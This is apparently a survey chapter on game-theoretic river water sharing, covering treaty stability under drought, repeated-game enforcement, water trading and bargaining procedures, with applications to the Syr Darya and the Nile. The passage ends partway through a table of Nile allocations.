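Agent 1 passes on all its water, and agent 2 gets 36 without doing anything. If agents 1 and 3 had not cooperated, agent 2 would have had 35. Agent 2 can't get more by threatening to use all the water the pair sends, because it would only harm itself by using more than 6 units.

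### What to assume about the outsiders

Ambec and Ehlers consider two extremes, in which either every outsider acts alone or all outsiders cooperate with one another. They prove that a group never does worse than it would if every outsider acted alone, so this is the pessimistic assumption.

Under the pessimistic assumption, the downstream incremental solution is still the only one that respects every group's minimum and maximum. With satiation points, the harder part is showing that split groups, such as agents 1 and 3, have no objection. If these two can send water past agent 2, agent 2 must be satiated. The solution never gives an agent more than its satiated benefit, so any extra value on that stretch goes to agents 1 and 3. With inflows of (4, 6, 2), for example, the three agents get 96 in total and agent 2 gets at most 36. That leaves at least 60 for agents 1 and 3, who could secure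 54 as a pair.

Under the optimistic assumption, a river with four agents may have no division that everyone accepts. With three agents, such a division always exists, but it may not be the downstream incremental solution. On the (5, 5, 0) river, that solution gives agent 2 only 35, and agent 2 could refuse to sign, expecting to get 36 if the other two sign a treaty without it. The division (35, 36, 330.5) satisfies all three agents.

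Ambec and Ehlers use these benefit functions to show it:

- b_1(x) = 50x − x²/2
- b_2(x) = b_3(x) = 100x − 10x²
- b_4(x) = 100x − x²

Agents 2 and 3 each want 5 units. Inflows of (40, 4, 4, 40) produce the effect, but those printed in the 2006 working paper, (33, 4, 4, 37), don't because of an arithmetic slip. If agent 2 stays out, the other three gain by sending water past it, even though it takes one unit. Agent 2 then gets its maximum of 250, and agent 3 would likewise get 250 by staying out. Agents 1 and 4 can secure 1,200 and 2,400 from their own inflows. These four amounts add up to 4,100, which is more than the 4,098.75 the whole river can yield.

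Both middle agents expect the others to keep an agreement going without them, and they can't both be right. The shortfall in this example is only about 0.03 percent of the total, so a slight cost of staying out would be enough to restore agreement. According to Ambec and Ehlers, economists who study pollution treaties disagree because they also make different assumptions about what the others do when one leaves. Chander and Tulkens find that a global treaty can be stable, assuming that cooperation ends when a country leaves, while Carraro and Siniscalco find that it can't, assuming that the remaining countries continue to cooperate.

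Ambec and Ehlers also show that no group of consecutive agents can object to the downstream incremental solution, whatever the outsiders do, if and only if the welfare each agent can get on its own doesn't depend on how the others cooperate. This makes the check much shorter, because an arbitrator only has to determine, for each agent, whether a deal among the others could bring it extra water. In the money example, no deal could, because nobody ever has enough. The published article, *Sharing a river among satiable agents* (2008), contains all three results.

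It is not enough to check only the cases where the other agents all act alone or all cooperate with each other. With the same four benefit functions and inflows of (33, 4, 5, 35), agent 2 gets 240 in both cases. But if only agents 1 and 4 cooperate, they send water past agent 2, which then gets 250. If agent 3 joins them, it can give agent 4 some of its own water, so sending more from agent 1 is no longer worth the unit agent 2 would take.

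### Dry years

Passing the core check means that every group has a reason to sign, but it doesn't guarantee that they will comply later, since no higher authority can force a sovereign state to release water. From 1992 to 1997, for example, Mexico fell short of the deliveries it owed the United States under a 1944 treaty. During the drought of 1998 to 2000, Israel told Jordan that it could not deliver the full amount set in their 1994 treaty, which had no rule for sharing extreme shortages.

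Ambec and colleagues study treaties that fix releases and payments before anyone knows the year's flow. Country i promises to pass on w_i units for a payment of τ_i. Once the flow is known, it keeps its promise only if

τ_i ≥ b_i(e_i + w_{i−1}) − b_i(e_i + w_{i−1} − w_i).

The right-hand side is the benefit the country gives up by releasing the water. The payment stays the same as the flow falls, but this benefit rises because each unit of water is worth more when there is less of it.

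Suppose a treaty for the money example fixes the efficient releases for a normal inflow of 169 units, so that agent 1 must pass on 160. Under the downstream incremental solution, agent 1 receives 30, which equals the benefit it gives up by releasing the water in a normal year. If only 164 units enter, releasing 160 leaves it with 4 units, worth 6, for a total of 36 including the payment. Keeping all the water is worth 38.4, so it breaks the treaty. Under the upstream incremental solution, the payment is 160, and agent 1 complies whenever it has 160 units to release.

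In any core agreement, the payment for water crossing a border must at least cover the loss of the countries above it and can't exceed the gain of the countries below. The upstream incremental solution always sets the payment at the top of this range, so a country that breaks the treaty loses as much as possible. Ambec and colleagues prove that the upstream incremental solution holds at lower flows than any other core agreement, and that the downstream incremental solution is the least robust, failing as soon as the flow at the source drops below normal. If benefits can reach a maximum, the capped version of the upstream incremental solution holds at the lowest flows among core agreements that respect the caps.

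The theorem identifies the most robust agreement, which may be far more generous than necessary. In the example, a payment of 38 would be enough to keep agent 1 in the treaty at any inflow of at least 160, so the other 122 would not improve compliance at those inflows.

### Treaties that adjust to the flow

A treaty can also set shares of the flow instead of fixed amounts. If the payments stay fixed, upstream countries may still keep the water in a drought, and the upstream incremental solution is again the most robust. Fixed releases are common, though, and Ambec, Dinar and McKinney (2011) note in *Fixed Water Sharing Agreements Sustainable to Drought* that irrigation communities use them too.

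It also matters which country the fixed amount protects. In *Climate change and the stability of water allocation agreements*, Ansink and Ruijs compared such treaties for two countries that split the gain equally. Treaties that fix the amount the upstream country releases were less stable than treaties that fix shares, while treaties that fix the amount it may keep were more stable, because the downstream country then bears the shortage in a drought. A lower average flow also made agreements less stable.

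If both releases and payments depend on the flow, countries can always design the treaty so that upstream countries comply. For each possible flow, the payments have to give every group of countries at least what it could secure at that flow. The countries from the top of the river down to country i then do at least as well as they would if country i kept the water, so the payment must cover country i's loss from releasing it. The 1996 Ganges treaty between India and Bangladesh partly does this, since its formula for dividing the water depends on the flow at the Farakka barrage.

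Such treaties need a flow measurement that both sides accept. In *Flow Variability and Data Sharing in Transboundary River Treaties*, Ansink, Gudmundsson and Houba model parties who can pay to make a noisy public measurement more accurate. In their model, accuracy is worth less on rivers with more variable flow if benefits are concave. This may help explain why countries often share little data on the rivers where one would expect them to need it most.

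### The Syr Darya

Ambec and colleagues apply their theory to the Syr Darya, one of the two main rivers that feed the Aral Sea. About three quarters of its water forms in Kyrgyzstan, which wants to release water from its Toktogul reservoir in winter to generate electricity for heating. Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, downstream, need the water in summer for cotton and wheat.

Under the 1998 Bishkek agreement, Kyrgyzstan released 3.25 billion cubic metres in summer and supplied 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours of summer electricity. In return it received $22 million worth of coal from Kazakhstan and $48.5 million worth of gas and electricity from Uzbekistan. The parties later reduced the summer release to 1.3 billion cubic metres for 2000 and 2.5 billion for 2001.

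Ambec and colleagues estimate the value of the water to each country and work out the payments to Kyrgyzstan under the two incremental solutions.

| Year | Release (billion m³) | Downstream incremental ($ million) | Upstream incremental ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 3.25 | 33.3 | 1,633 |
| 2000 | 1.3 | 13.2 | 682 |
| 2001 | 2.5 | 25.5 | 1,277 |

They then compare these payments with Kyrgyzstan's loss at the river's inflows over the past hundred years. For the 1998 release, the loss ranges from $31.5 million in the wettest years to $34.4 million in the driest. The downstream incremental payment would not cover this loss when the inflow is below roughly 11.7 billion cubic metres, which happens in about half of all years according to their table, though they write 40 percent in the text. The upstream incremental payment would always cover it, but so would the $70.5 million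 in the actual treaty.

By these estimates, drought was a minor threat to the agreement, since the loss varies by only $3 million and the real payment was twice the largest loss. The upstream incremental payment would have been 23 times the real one without improving compliance. However, the calculation varies only the inflow. Ambec and colleagues mention that extremely cold winters in Kyrgyzstan also worsen the conflict, and a cold winter would raise the value of the water held back for heating.

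The actual record is worse than one would expect from these numbers. Abbink, Moller and O'Hara (2005) report in *The Syr Darya River Conflict* that the agreements to swap summer water for winter fuel were generally unsuccessful, notably because the parties did not trust each other. Trust matters because Kyrgyzstan has to release the water months before the winter fuel arrives, and the downstream countries could then decide not to send it. Murthy and Mendikulova argue in a law review article that the river's main treaties are too rigid for the countries to manage the water to everyone's benefit.

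### Agreements that repeat every year

*Self-enforcing Agreements on Water Allocation* (Ansink, 2009) analyses an exchange of this kind between two countries that share a river. Each year the upstream country releases water before the downstream country pays, and both the release and the payment depend on the river's flow.

Suppose 25 units enter at agent 1 each year, and the benefit from using x units is 3√x for agent 1 and 4√x for agent 2. Agent 1 could get a benefit of 15 by using all the water. In the efficient plan, it keeps 9 units and passes on 16, giving the agents benefits of 9 and 16. Agent 2's payment to agent 1, s, must be at least 6 to leave agent 1 no worse off and at most 16 to leave agent 2 no worse off.

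If the agents met only once, the exchange would fail. Agent 2 would gain nothing by paying after it received the water, so agent 1 wouldn't deliver any. When the exchange repeats, each can punish the other later. Ansink proves that if the agents care enough about the future, any efficient agreement that benefits both can last.

But the punishment has to be believable. If a breach ended all cooperation, both countries would suffer and would soon want to negotiate a return to the treaty. Ansink therefore uses a penance, in which the offender must do its part for one or more years while the other country does nothing in return. Cooperation then resumes. The injured country does well during this period, so it has no reason to end the penance early.

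Agent 2 can punish a breach sooner than agent 1 can. If agent 1 keeps the water, agent 2 can withhold the payment that same year, but if agent 2 doesn't pay, it has already used the water, and agent 1 can't respond until the next year. Let δ be the present value to agent 2 of one unit of benefit a year from now. By not paying, agent 2 saves s now, but next year it must pay without receiving the water, which is worth 16 to it. It therefore pays only if s ≤ 16δ.

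| δ | Largest payment | Agent 1's welfare | Agent 2's welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 23.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 21 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.375 | 6 | 15 | 10 |

At δ = 0.375, agent 2 gets the whole gain of 10, which is the downstream incremental solution. This is the last agreement to survive as δ falls. Below 0.375, agent 2 wouldn't even pay 6, so no agreement lasts. Ansink's conclusion that the downstream incremental solution is the only lasting agreement when countries discount the future heavily enough is therefore too strong in this example.

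Agent 1 has the advantage if agent 2 pays before receiving the water, as Ansink points out. Agent 1 can then take the money and keep the water. It gains 6 but loses next year's payment, so the payment s must be at least 6/δ. With δ = 0.5, that minimum is 12, whereas the payment could be at most 8 when the water came first.

In *Sustainable agreements on stochastic river flow*, Ansink and Houba (2016) apply a repeated game to several types of treaty and conclude that lasting agreements allow downstream agents to take the larger share of the gains. The strength of this effect depends on how patient the agents are. In the example, agent 2 is guaranteed at least half of the gain only if δ is below about 0.69.

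### Why the two results differ

Ambec and colleagues find that paying upstream countries as much as possible makes an agreement last, but paying them less works better in the repeated game, which models a different kind of breach.

| | Ambec and colleagues | Ansink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach they test for | Upstream country keeps the water | Either country fails to do its part |
| Payment | Fixed before the flow is known | Changes with the flow |
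| Upstream country's cost of a breach | This year's payment | This year's payment and a penance |
| Downstream country's cost of a breach | Not modelled | A penance, starting next year |

In the drought model, the downstream country pays whenever it receives the water. A larger payment only makes the upstream country more willing to keep the agreement, so there is no reason to limit it. Ambec and colleagues mention that a downstream country might refuse to buy its water in a wet year, but they set this aside. In Ansink's model, the payment already adjusts to cover the upstream country's loss in a dry year. The remaining problem is the downstream country's temptation not to pay, which grows with the payment.

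A real treaty with fixed terms can face both risks. If δ is 0.5 in the two-agent example, agent 2 will pay at most 8. If agent 1 considers only the current year, as Ambec and colleagues assume, it will release 16 units for that payment until its inflow falls below about 18.8, a quarter less than normal. If δ is 0.75, the payment can rise to 12, and the treaty holds until the inflow falls below 16, the minimum agent 1 needs to make the release.

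Reducing the release in dry years is much cheaper than raising the payment. At an inflow of 16, the efficient release is 10.24 units, and a payment of 4.8 is enough to cover agent 1's loss.

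## Getting the agents to carry out the division themselves

The treaties in the previous section start from an efficient plan, which can't be worked out without knowing every agent's benefit function. If the arbitrator doesn't know these functions and can't impose shares, the agents need a procedure that leads them to the efficient plan by their own choices. *Cooperation and equity in the river sharing problem* (Ambec and Ehlers, 2007) discusses two kinds of procedure, water markets and negotiation rules.

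### Selling water to the next agent down

In *Trading water along a river*, Wang (2011) lets each agent sell water only to the agent directly below it. Wang shows that these sales are enough to reach the efficient plan and that the resulting welfare lies in the core.

In the money example, all 169 units enter at agent 1, and the benefit functions are 3√x, 4√x and 12√x. Agent 1 can't sell directly to agent 3, which values water most, but agent 2 can buy water and resell it. Suppose each pair of neighbours trades until one more unit is worth the same to both.

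| Sale | Agent 1 holds | Agent 2 holds | Agent 3 holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 169 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 sells 108.2 to agent 2 | 60.8 | 108.2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 sells 97.3 to agent 3 | 60.8 | 10.8 | 97.3 |
| Agent 1 sells 35.0 to agent 2 | 25.8 | 45.9 | 97.3 |
| Agent 2 sells 31.5 to agent 3 | 25.8 | 14.3 | 128.9 |
| Further sales approach | 9 | 16 | 144 |

After the second sale, another unit is worth 0.61 to agent 2 and only 0.19 to agent 1, so agent 2 buys more from agent 1. If the agents sign these contracts before the season, the water has to flow only once. Agent 1 lets 160 units pass, agent 2 keeps 16 of them, and 144 reach agent 3.

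Trading continues as long as some agent values a unit more than an agent upstream does. If agent 3 values a unit more than agent 1, for example, then agent 2 values it more than agent 1, or agent 3 values it more than agent 2, so at least one pair of neighbours can still trade. No sale ever has to be reversed, because after a pair stops trading, later sales by agents above or below can only make the pair's upstream agent value water less or its downstream agent value it more, which leads to another sale in the same direction. When all trading ends, marginal benefits are equal across every border that sold water has crossed and don't rise downstream across any other border, as an efficient plan requires.

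The prices determine how well each agent does. At 1/2 per unit, welfare is (89, 8, 72), as when the agents traded rights under the no-transfer rule. No group could do better with only its own water, because its members could have traded just among themselves at that price, and each already uses the amount that suits it best. If each sale in the table is instead priced at what one more unit is worth to both agents when they stop trading, agent 1 sells its first 108 units for only 0.19 each, and welfare is (47.2, 61.3, 60.5). This division is also in the core, but agent 2, as the middleman, does far better than at the price of 1/2.

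Wang also finds that the agents above any border get more in total than under the downstream incremental solution and less than under the upstream one. Apart from ties, this is true of every division in the core, so it doesn't narrow the range of prices further.

Selling through agent 2 removes the risk, seen in the canal game, that agent 2 takes water meant for agent 3. But this works only if agent 2 accepts that agent 1 owns the water. In *River coalitions and water trade* (Ansink, Gengenbach and Weikard, 2017), agents first decide whether to sign an agreement recognising each other's rights. With four or more agents, a complete market may not emerge, because an agent that doesn't sign can take water on its way to a buyer further downstream.

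Water quality can complicate even a sale between two agents. In *A Bilateral River Bargaining Problem with Negative Externality* (2019), extracting water of a given quality costs the downstream agent more, and both agents must still gain from the deal.

### Bargaining with a random proposer

*River Sharing* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Ko, 2018), later published as *Decentralized mechanisms for river sharing* (2019), presents a two-stage negotiation for agents who know each other's benefit functions. The outsider who runs it knows only the inflows and the order of the agents. An established convention could replace the outsider, provided that it depends only on facts anyone can check.

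1. Going down the river, each agent announces how much water it will use. The last agent gets whatever remains.
2. The agents bargain over payments. In each round, a random draw picks one agent to propose a division of the total benefit. If everyone accepts, the agents carry it out. If anyone refuses, a new round starts with a new draw.

While the talks go on, each agent uses its own inflow. Delay makes the agents worse off because they discount later benefits by a factor δ per round. The outsider controls only the probability that each agent gets to propose, which may depend on the amounts announced in the first stage.

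### The argument for two agents

In the two-agent river from the previous section, 25 units enter at agent 1 and the benefit functions are 3√x and 4√x. Without a deal, the agents get d_1 = 15 and d_2 = 0. Let B be the total benefit from the announced amounts, and suppose that the gain from a deal, G = B − d_1 − d_2, is positive. Agent 1 proposes with probability p and agent 2 with probability 1 − p. Before the proposer is drawn, agent 1 expects welfare V_1 and agent 2 expects V_2. Gudmundsson and colleagues assume that each agent uses the same strategy in every round.

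1. An agent that refuses an offer gets one round without a deal and then returns to the same situation. Refusing is therefore worth r_i = (1 − δ)d_i + δV_i, and the agent accepts any offer of at least r_i.
2. The two agents can't expect more than B between them, so r_1 + r_2 is at most (1 − δ)(d_1 + d_2) + δB, which equals B − (1 − δ)G. This is less than B. Whoever proposes can therefore offer the other its r and keep more than its own r, so the agents agree in the first round.
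3. Since they agree at once, V_1 + V_2 = B, and the proposer keeps exactly (1 − δ)G on top of its own r.
4. Agent 1 thus gets r_1 in any case and the extra amount with probability p, so V_1 = (1 − δ)d_1 + δV_1 + p(1 − δ)G. Solving this gives V_1 = d_1 + pG. In the same way, V_2 = d_2 + (1 − p)G.

The factor δ drops out of the average division, so the agents don't have to be patient. It does affect how much the division depends on who is drawn to propose. With the efficient plan, G is 10. If p = 1/2 and δ = 0.9, the division is (20.5, 4.5) when agent 1 proposes and (19.5, 5.5) when agent 2 does, for an average of (20, 5).

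Now go back to the first stage. If agent 1 announces x_1, its expected welfare is

15 + p(3√x_1 + 4√(25 − x_1) − 15).

If p is positive and doesn't depend on x_1, agent 1 does best by maximizing the total benefit, which means announcing 9 units. Agent 2 gets the other 16, and the plan is efficient.

If the outsider rewarded agent 1 for generosity by setting p equal to the fraction of the water it passes on, agent 1 would pass on too much. It would keep only about 3 units, because it would gain more from the better chance to propose than it would lose in benefit, and the total would fall from 25 to about 24.

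### Which divisions the outsider can reach

With any number of agents, agent i's expected payoff is b_i(e_i) + p_iG, where p_i is its chance to propose. The asymmetric Nash solution, which Houba and colleagues apply to rivers, has the same formula with bargaining power in place of p_i.

Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that the negotiation leads to the efficient plan for all benefit functions if and only if each agent's chance depends only on the inflows and the amounts used upstream of it. An agent's choice can therefore affect only the chances of agents downstream. (One sentence in the 2018 version reverses this.) They propose three ways to set the chances.

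- **Constant ratio:** each agent's chance is λ times that of the agent just above it. With λ = 1, all chances are equal. This follows if every two-agent river splits the gain in the same proportions and if removing the first or last agent leaves the ratios between the others unchanged.
- **Water available:** agent 1's chance is its share of the total inflow. Agent 2 then gets a part of the remaining chance, equal to the water present at its location divided by all the water still to be used there and below, and so on down the river.
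- **Inflows:** each agent's chance is its share of the total inflow. This follows if agent 1's chance is its share of the inflow and if merging the top two agents adds up their chances.

With inflows of (144, 0, 25) and the benefit functions from the money example, the agents get benefits of (36, 0, 60) without a deal and can gain a total of 73 by making one.

| Chances | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Expected welfare |
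| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 60.3, 24.3, 84.3 |
| Constant ratio, λ = 1/2 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 77.7, 20.9, 70.4 |
| Water available | 0.852 | 0.125 | 0.023 | 98.2, 9.1, 61.7 |
| Inflows | 0.852 | 0 | 0.148 | 98.2, 0, 70.8 |

In the last row, agent 2 gets nothing whether it announces the efficient 16 units or 100, so it has no reason to choose or avoid the efficient plan. The efficient outcome is certain only if every agent has a positive chance.

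Agents might also coordinate their announcements. Gudmundsson and colleagues conjecture that the chances then can't depend on the announced amounts. If so, the method based on available water would fail, but the other two would still work.

Like the step-by-step division of Béal and colleagues, the procedure guarantees each agent what it could get alone but doesn't guarantee groups what they could get together. In the example where that division fell outside the core, agent 3 has practically no use for water. With equal chances, the procedure would give agent 3 even more than that division did, a third of the gain of 104, or 34.7. The other two would get 134.3 between them instead of the 169 they could get without agent 3.

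On a river with four or more agents, no way of setting the chances of proposing always leads to the efficient plan and also gives no part of the gain to agents that neither receive nor pass on water. Only the last agent's chance could depend on whether its neighbour sends it water, but the chances must add up to 1, so someone else's would have to change too. The last agent's chance therefore can't depend on this, and the outsider can keep a last agent that receives no water from sharing in the gain only by never letting it propose. The same reasoning then applies to the agent above it, and so on until nobody can propose. With three agents, the outsider can meet both requirements by letting agent 2 make every proposal, since any transfer involves agent 2.

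Gudmundsson and colleagues also simulated 100 random rivers with ten agents each. Under the downstream and upstream incremental solutions, one agent received about half of the gain on average, and half of the agents received almost nothing. Under the new divisions, the five agents with the largest shares received 70 to 75 percent of the gain. But a more even division isn't necessarily fairer if only two of the ten agents created the gain.

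### When benefits are private

The random-proposer negotiation requires agents to know each other's benefits, because agent 1 has to work out the efficient plan before anyone else has announced anything. Sales between neighbours require less information, since no agent has to know the benefits of everyone along the river. But agent 2 has to judge what agent 3 will pay, and a buyer who can hide how much it values water has a reason to understate it.

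In the two-agent river, agent 1 can gain by overstating its benefits. Suppose an arbitrator asks both agents for their benefit functions and applies the downstream incremental solution, under which agent 2 pays agent 1 exactly what agent 1 loses by letting water pass downstream. If agent 1 reports 3.5√x instead of 3√x, the arbitrator lets it keep 10.8 units instead of 9 and awards it almost the same payment as before. Its true welfare rises from 15 to about 15.9, and agent 2's falls from 10 to 9.1.

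One standard remedy gives each agent the whole gain that its participation makes possible, so no agent can profit from a false report. Here, agent 1 would receive 16 and agent 2 would pay only 6. The agents could cover the missing 10 with fixed fees, but each fee has to be small enough that an agent with little to gain still takes part.

The gain from a deal then depends heavily on the inflows. Suppose agent 2's benefit function could be anything from 3√x to 5√x. If all 25 units enter at agent 1, a deal yields a gain of at least 6.2. If 9 units enter at agent 1 and 16 at agent 2, the gain can be zero, which would leave nothing to pay the fees with.

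This probably explains why the existing results require unequal inflows. *Efficient trading on a network with incomplete information* (Lu and Wang, 2014) studies three agents in a line, each of whom knows only its own benefit from water. The middle agent may be a buyer, a seller or both. If the initial amounts of water are very unequal, there is a procedure that always reaches the efficient plan, makes honest reports the best choice, leaves no agent worse off for taking part, and needs no outside money. *The river sharing problem with incomplete information* (Wang, 2022) finds a procedure with the same properties for two upstream agents and one downstream agent who keep their satiation points private. This result requires each upstream agent to have sufficiently more water than the downstream agent. Both results cover only three agents, and they show that a procedure exists without providing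 one that negotiators could use.

### Making offers in a fixed order

The proposer can also be chosen without a random draw. Gudmundsson and colleagues note that Ambec and Sprumont's 2000 working paper already contained a game that leads to the downstream incremental solution. In a simple version of the idea, the agents make offers in a fixed order, starting with the one farthest downstream. In the money example, agent 3 makes an offer to the other two. If either refuses, agent 3 drops out and agent 2 makes an offer to agent 1. If agent 1 refuses, it keeps its water and gets 39.

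If agent 3's offer were refused, agent 2 would offer agent 1 just 39 and keep 26 of their joint 65. Agent 3 therefore has to offer them 39 and 26, and keeps 104 for itself. Suppose instead that agent 1 makes the first offer and takes its water with it if the others refuse. Agents 2 and 3 would then get nothing by refusing, so they accept any offer, and agent 1 gets practically all 169. Changing only the order of the offers moves the outcome from the downstream to the upstream incremental solution.

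These games also require that an agent whose offer fails actually leaves. Agent 3 would still want to buy water after a refusal, and agent 1 would still want to sell it, so someone has to stop them from negotiating again. In the random-proposer negotiation, a refusal only delays the deal, so nobody has to enforce an exclusion.

Real negotiations can involve more than one issue. *A Stochastic Multiple Players Multi-Issues Bargaining Model for the Piave River Basin* simulates alternating offers among users of the Piave, a river in north-east Italy. The users bargain over the quantity and quality of the water without knowing how much there will be.

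The negotiation that Ansink and Weikard suggest for their sequential sharing rules also follows a fixed order, from the top down. It requires only claims, not benefit functions, but it doesn't give agent 1 a reason to accept the result. In the claims example, the proportional version leaves agent 1 with 28.6 units, when it could have 50 by walking away. The agents below can't pay agent 1 to stay, so they depend on it accepting the two-claimant rule in advance and keeping its word. The repeated games in the previous section could give agent 1 a reason to do so, but only if the agents below have something to withhold.

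## A full application to the Nile

Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia have negotiated over the Nile for fifteen years without agreeing on how to divide the water or on a procedure for deciding. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero apply their rules for water rights to the river. Their example shows what each country would receive and how much that depends on the data.

### Who supplies the water and who uses it

The Nile has two main branches. The White Nile leaves Lake Victoria in Uganda, crosses South Sudan and reaches Khartoum, the capital of Sudan. There it meets the Blue Nile, which rises in Ethiopia. Further downstream, the Atbara brings more water from Ethiopia. The river then crosses the desert to Egypt, which adds no water to it. Eleven countries have land in the basin.

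The flows below come from *Hydrologic Regime in the Nile Basin*, a map by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and are in cubic kilometres (km³) a year. One cubic kilometre is a billion cubic metres.

| Place | Mean annual flow (km³) |
| --- | --- |
| White Nile at Mongalla, above the Sudd swamps | 36.0 |
| White Nile leaving the Sudd | 16.1 |
| Sobat, joining below the Sudd | 13.5 |
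| White Nile at Khartoum | 26.0 |
| Blue Nile at Khartoum | 48.3 |
| Atbara at its mouth | 11.1 |
| Main Nile at Dongola, above Egypt's reservoir | 84.1 |

More than half of the water that passes Mongalla disappears in the Sudd, a vast wetland in South Sudan. The Blue Nile, the Atbara and the Sobat, which carry mostly Ethiopian water, together bring about 73 km³ a year. The records cover different periods, so the figures don't add up exactly, but Ethiopia clearly supplies most of the water that reaches Egypt.

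Most of the water is used downstream. Farmers in the basin withdraw about 82 km³ a year for irrigation, 80 percent of it in Egypt and 17 percent in Sudan, according to *Water Demand, Use and Hydraulic Infrastructure*, an atlas chapter with data up to 2014 from the Nile Basin Initiative, the basin governments' joint body.

This is consistent with taking in turn, because the upstream countries have first access to the water but have so far needed little of it. Uganda's irrigation schemes need 0.26 km³ and get practically all of it. Ethiopia's need 2.0 km³ and get 1.5, because Ethiopia has too few dams to store wet-season water for the dry season. Across the basin, the unmet need of existing schemes is only about 1.2 km³. The conflict is over future use, since every new upstream scheme would raise the claims of countries ahead of Egypt in the order.

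### Two sets of agreements

In 1929, Britain exchanged notes with Egypt on behalf of Sudan and its other territories in the basin. The notes, reproduced in the International Water Law Project's *Exchange of Notes between Her Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom*, barred irrigation or power works in those territories without Egypt's consent if the works would harm Egypt by reducing the river's flow, changing its timing or lowering the water level. This comes close to unlimited territorial integrity, with a veto for Egypt, the last agent. The notes did not cover Ethiopia, which Britain did not administer.

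Egypt and Sudan divided the whole river between themselves in 1959. The treaty, reproduced in FAO's *Agreement between the Republic of the Sudan and the United Arab Republic*, is based on an average flow of 84 km³ a year at Aswan. Egypt (then part of the United Arab Republic) keeps the 48 km³ it already used, and Sudan keeps its 4. The new Aswan reservoir loses 10. Of the remaining 22, Sudan gets 14.5 and Egypt 7.5, which brings their totals to 18.5 and 55.5. FAO's flow map attributes the one-to-three ratio of these totals to the two populations at the time, but the treaty doesn't mention population.

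The treaty also provides for claims by other countries. If Egypt and Sudan accept one, they deduct the amount equally from their own shares. Equal deductions take proportionally more from Sudan, the smaller user. Allowing Ethiopia 10 km³, for example, would reduce Egypt's water by 9 percent and Sudan's by 27 percent.

Deribe, in *The 1959 agreement "For the Full Utilization of the Nile Waters"*, calls the treaty the crux of the basin's problem and points out that it excluded the countries where the water originates. Ethiopia protested at the time that nobody had consulted it, according to allAfrica's *135 Years of Disputes Over the Nile* (2026).

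The upstream countries now have their own treaty, the Cooperative Framework Agreement. It came into force on 13 October 2024, after Ethiopia, Rwanda, Tanzania, Uganda and Burundi had ratified it and South Sudan had joined (Nile Basin Initiative, *Announcement by the Nile Basin States of the Entry into Force*, 2024). It commits them to equitable use and to avoiding significant harm, but it sets no amounts. The negotiators could not settle part of the article on water security, so they left it for a future Nile commission to resolve within six months of being set up (Nile Basin Initiative, *Cooperative Framework Agreement*). Egypt and Sudan declined to sign, Congo abstained, and Kenya had not completed its ratification when the treaty took effect (ABC News, *Nile basin nations say water-sharing accord has come into force*).

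The basin therefore has two treaties, and no government has signed both. The two countries furthest downstream signed one that specifies water quantities, and six countries upstream signed one that sets out principles.

### The Ethiopian dam and the talks in late 2026

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2011 and inaugurated it in September 2025. It can generate about 5,150 megawatts, and its reservoir holds about 74 km³, according to allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026). The reservoir can hold about a year and a half of the Blue Nile's flow.

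The dam doesn't fit the basic river model well. An upstream agent in the model benefits only from the water it keeps, whereas Ethiopia earns money by running water through turbines and releasing it downstream. Egypt and Sudan want a binding agreement on how Ethiopia operates the dam, especially in long droughts. Ethiopia rejects the 1959 shares and says it has a sovereign right to develop the river.

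There was no agreement by the end of November 2026. Egypt's water minister, Hani Sewilam, said in October that the country had exhausted all paths of negotiation (Egypt Independent, *Egypt reveals what happened behind closed doors with GERD negotiations*, 2026). That month the United States renewed its offer to mediate (Africa Intelligence, *Trump envoy offers new mediation on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam*, 2026). On 2 November, Egypt and Sudan reaffirmed their full rights under the 1959 treaty and insisted that the dam concerns only Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia (Egypt Independent, *Egypt-Sudan sign agreement to defend water security*, 2026).

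The upstream treaty has stalled too. Ethiopia's water minister blames Egyptian and Sudanese opposition for the delay in setting up the commission, according to Ranked News (2026). Africa Intelligence's *Cairo deploys water diplomacy in Kampala to counter Addis Ababa* (2026) reports that Egypt is also working through Uganda to slow the treaty.

One failed proposal resembles the payments in the welfare models. Egypt's foreign minister disclosed that Somalia had tried to mediate and that Ethiopia had rejected its proposal. allAfrica's *Egypt Reveals Somalia's Failed Mediation Effort in Dispute With Ethiopia* (2026) adds that, according to Egyptian media, the proposal included access for landlocked Ethiopia to a port south of Mogadishu. This would have been a payment in kind to the upstream country, though it would have come from Somalia, which has no stake in the dam.

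### Putting the river into the model

Martínez and Moreno-Ternero reduce the basin to six countries and take their data from AQUASTAT, FAO's water database. They estimate the inflows as follows.

- Lake Victoria supplies 33 km³. Tanzania gets credit for 51 percent of this and Uganda for 43 percent, in line with their parts of the lake's surface. Uganda also gets 2 km³ from Lake Albert.
- South Sudan gets credit for three rivers: the Bahr el Ghazal (1.5), the Pibor (3.1) and the Baro (13).
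- Ethiopia gets the Blue Nile's 52.6.
- Sudan gets 0.7 from the Atbara, and Egypt gets nothing.

The total inflow is 103.9 km³. Each country's total freshwater withdrawals stand in for its present allocation. These withdrawals add up to 121.66 km³, which is more than the inflow, so every figure is scaled down by about 15 percent. Egypt's 77.7 km³, for example, becomes 66.4 km³.

The rules assume a single line of agents, but Ethiopia is on a different branch of the Nile from Tanzania, Uganda and South Sudan. Under the geometric rule, each country keeps a fixed fraction γ of the water present, so Sudan applies its fraction to the water from both branches plus its own inflow of 0.7. Under the serial rule, each country shares its inflow equally with the countries downstream, so Tanzania's inflow is split five ways and Ethiopia's three ways. Placing Ethiopia on a single line between South Sudan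 and Sudan would raise its serial share from 17.5 to 28.0 by giving it White Nile water that never enters the country.

The no-transfer rule gives each country its inflow, which is the first column of figures.

| Country | Inflow | Scaled use | Full-transfer | γ = 1/4 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 3/4 | Serial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanzania | 16.8 | 4.4 | 0 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 3.4 |
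| Uganda | 16.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 15.3 | 7.4 |
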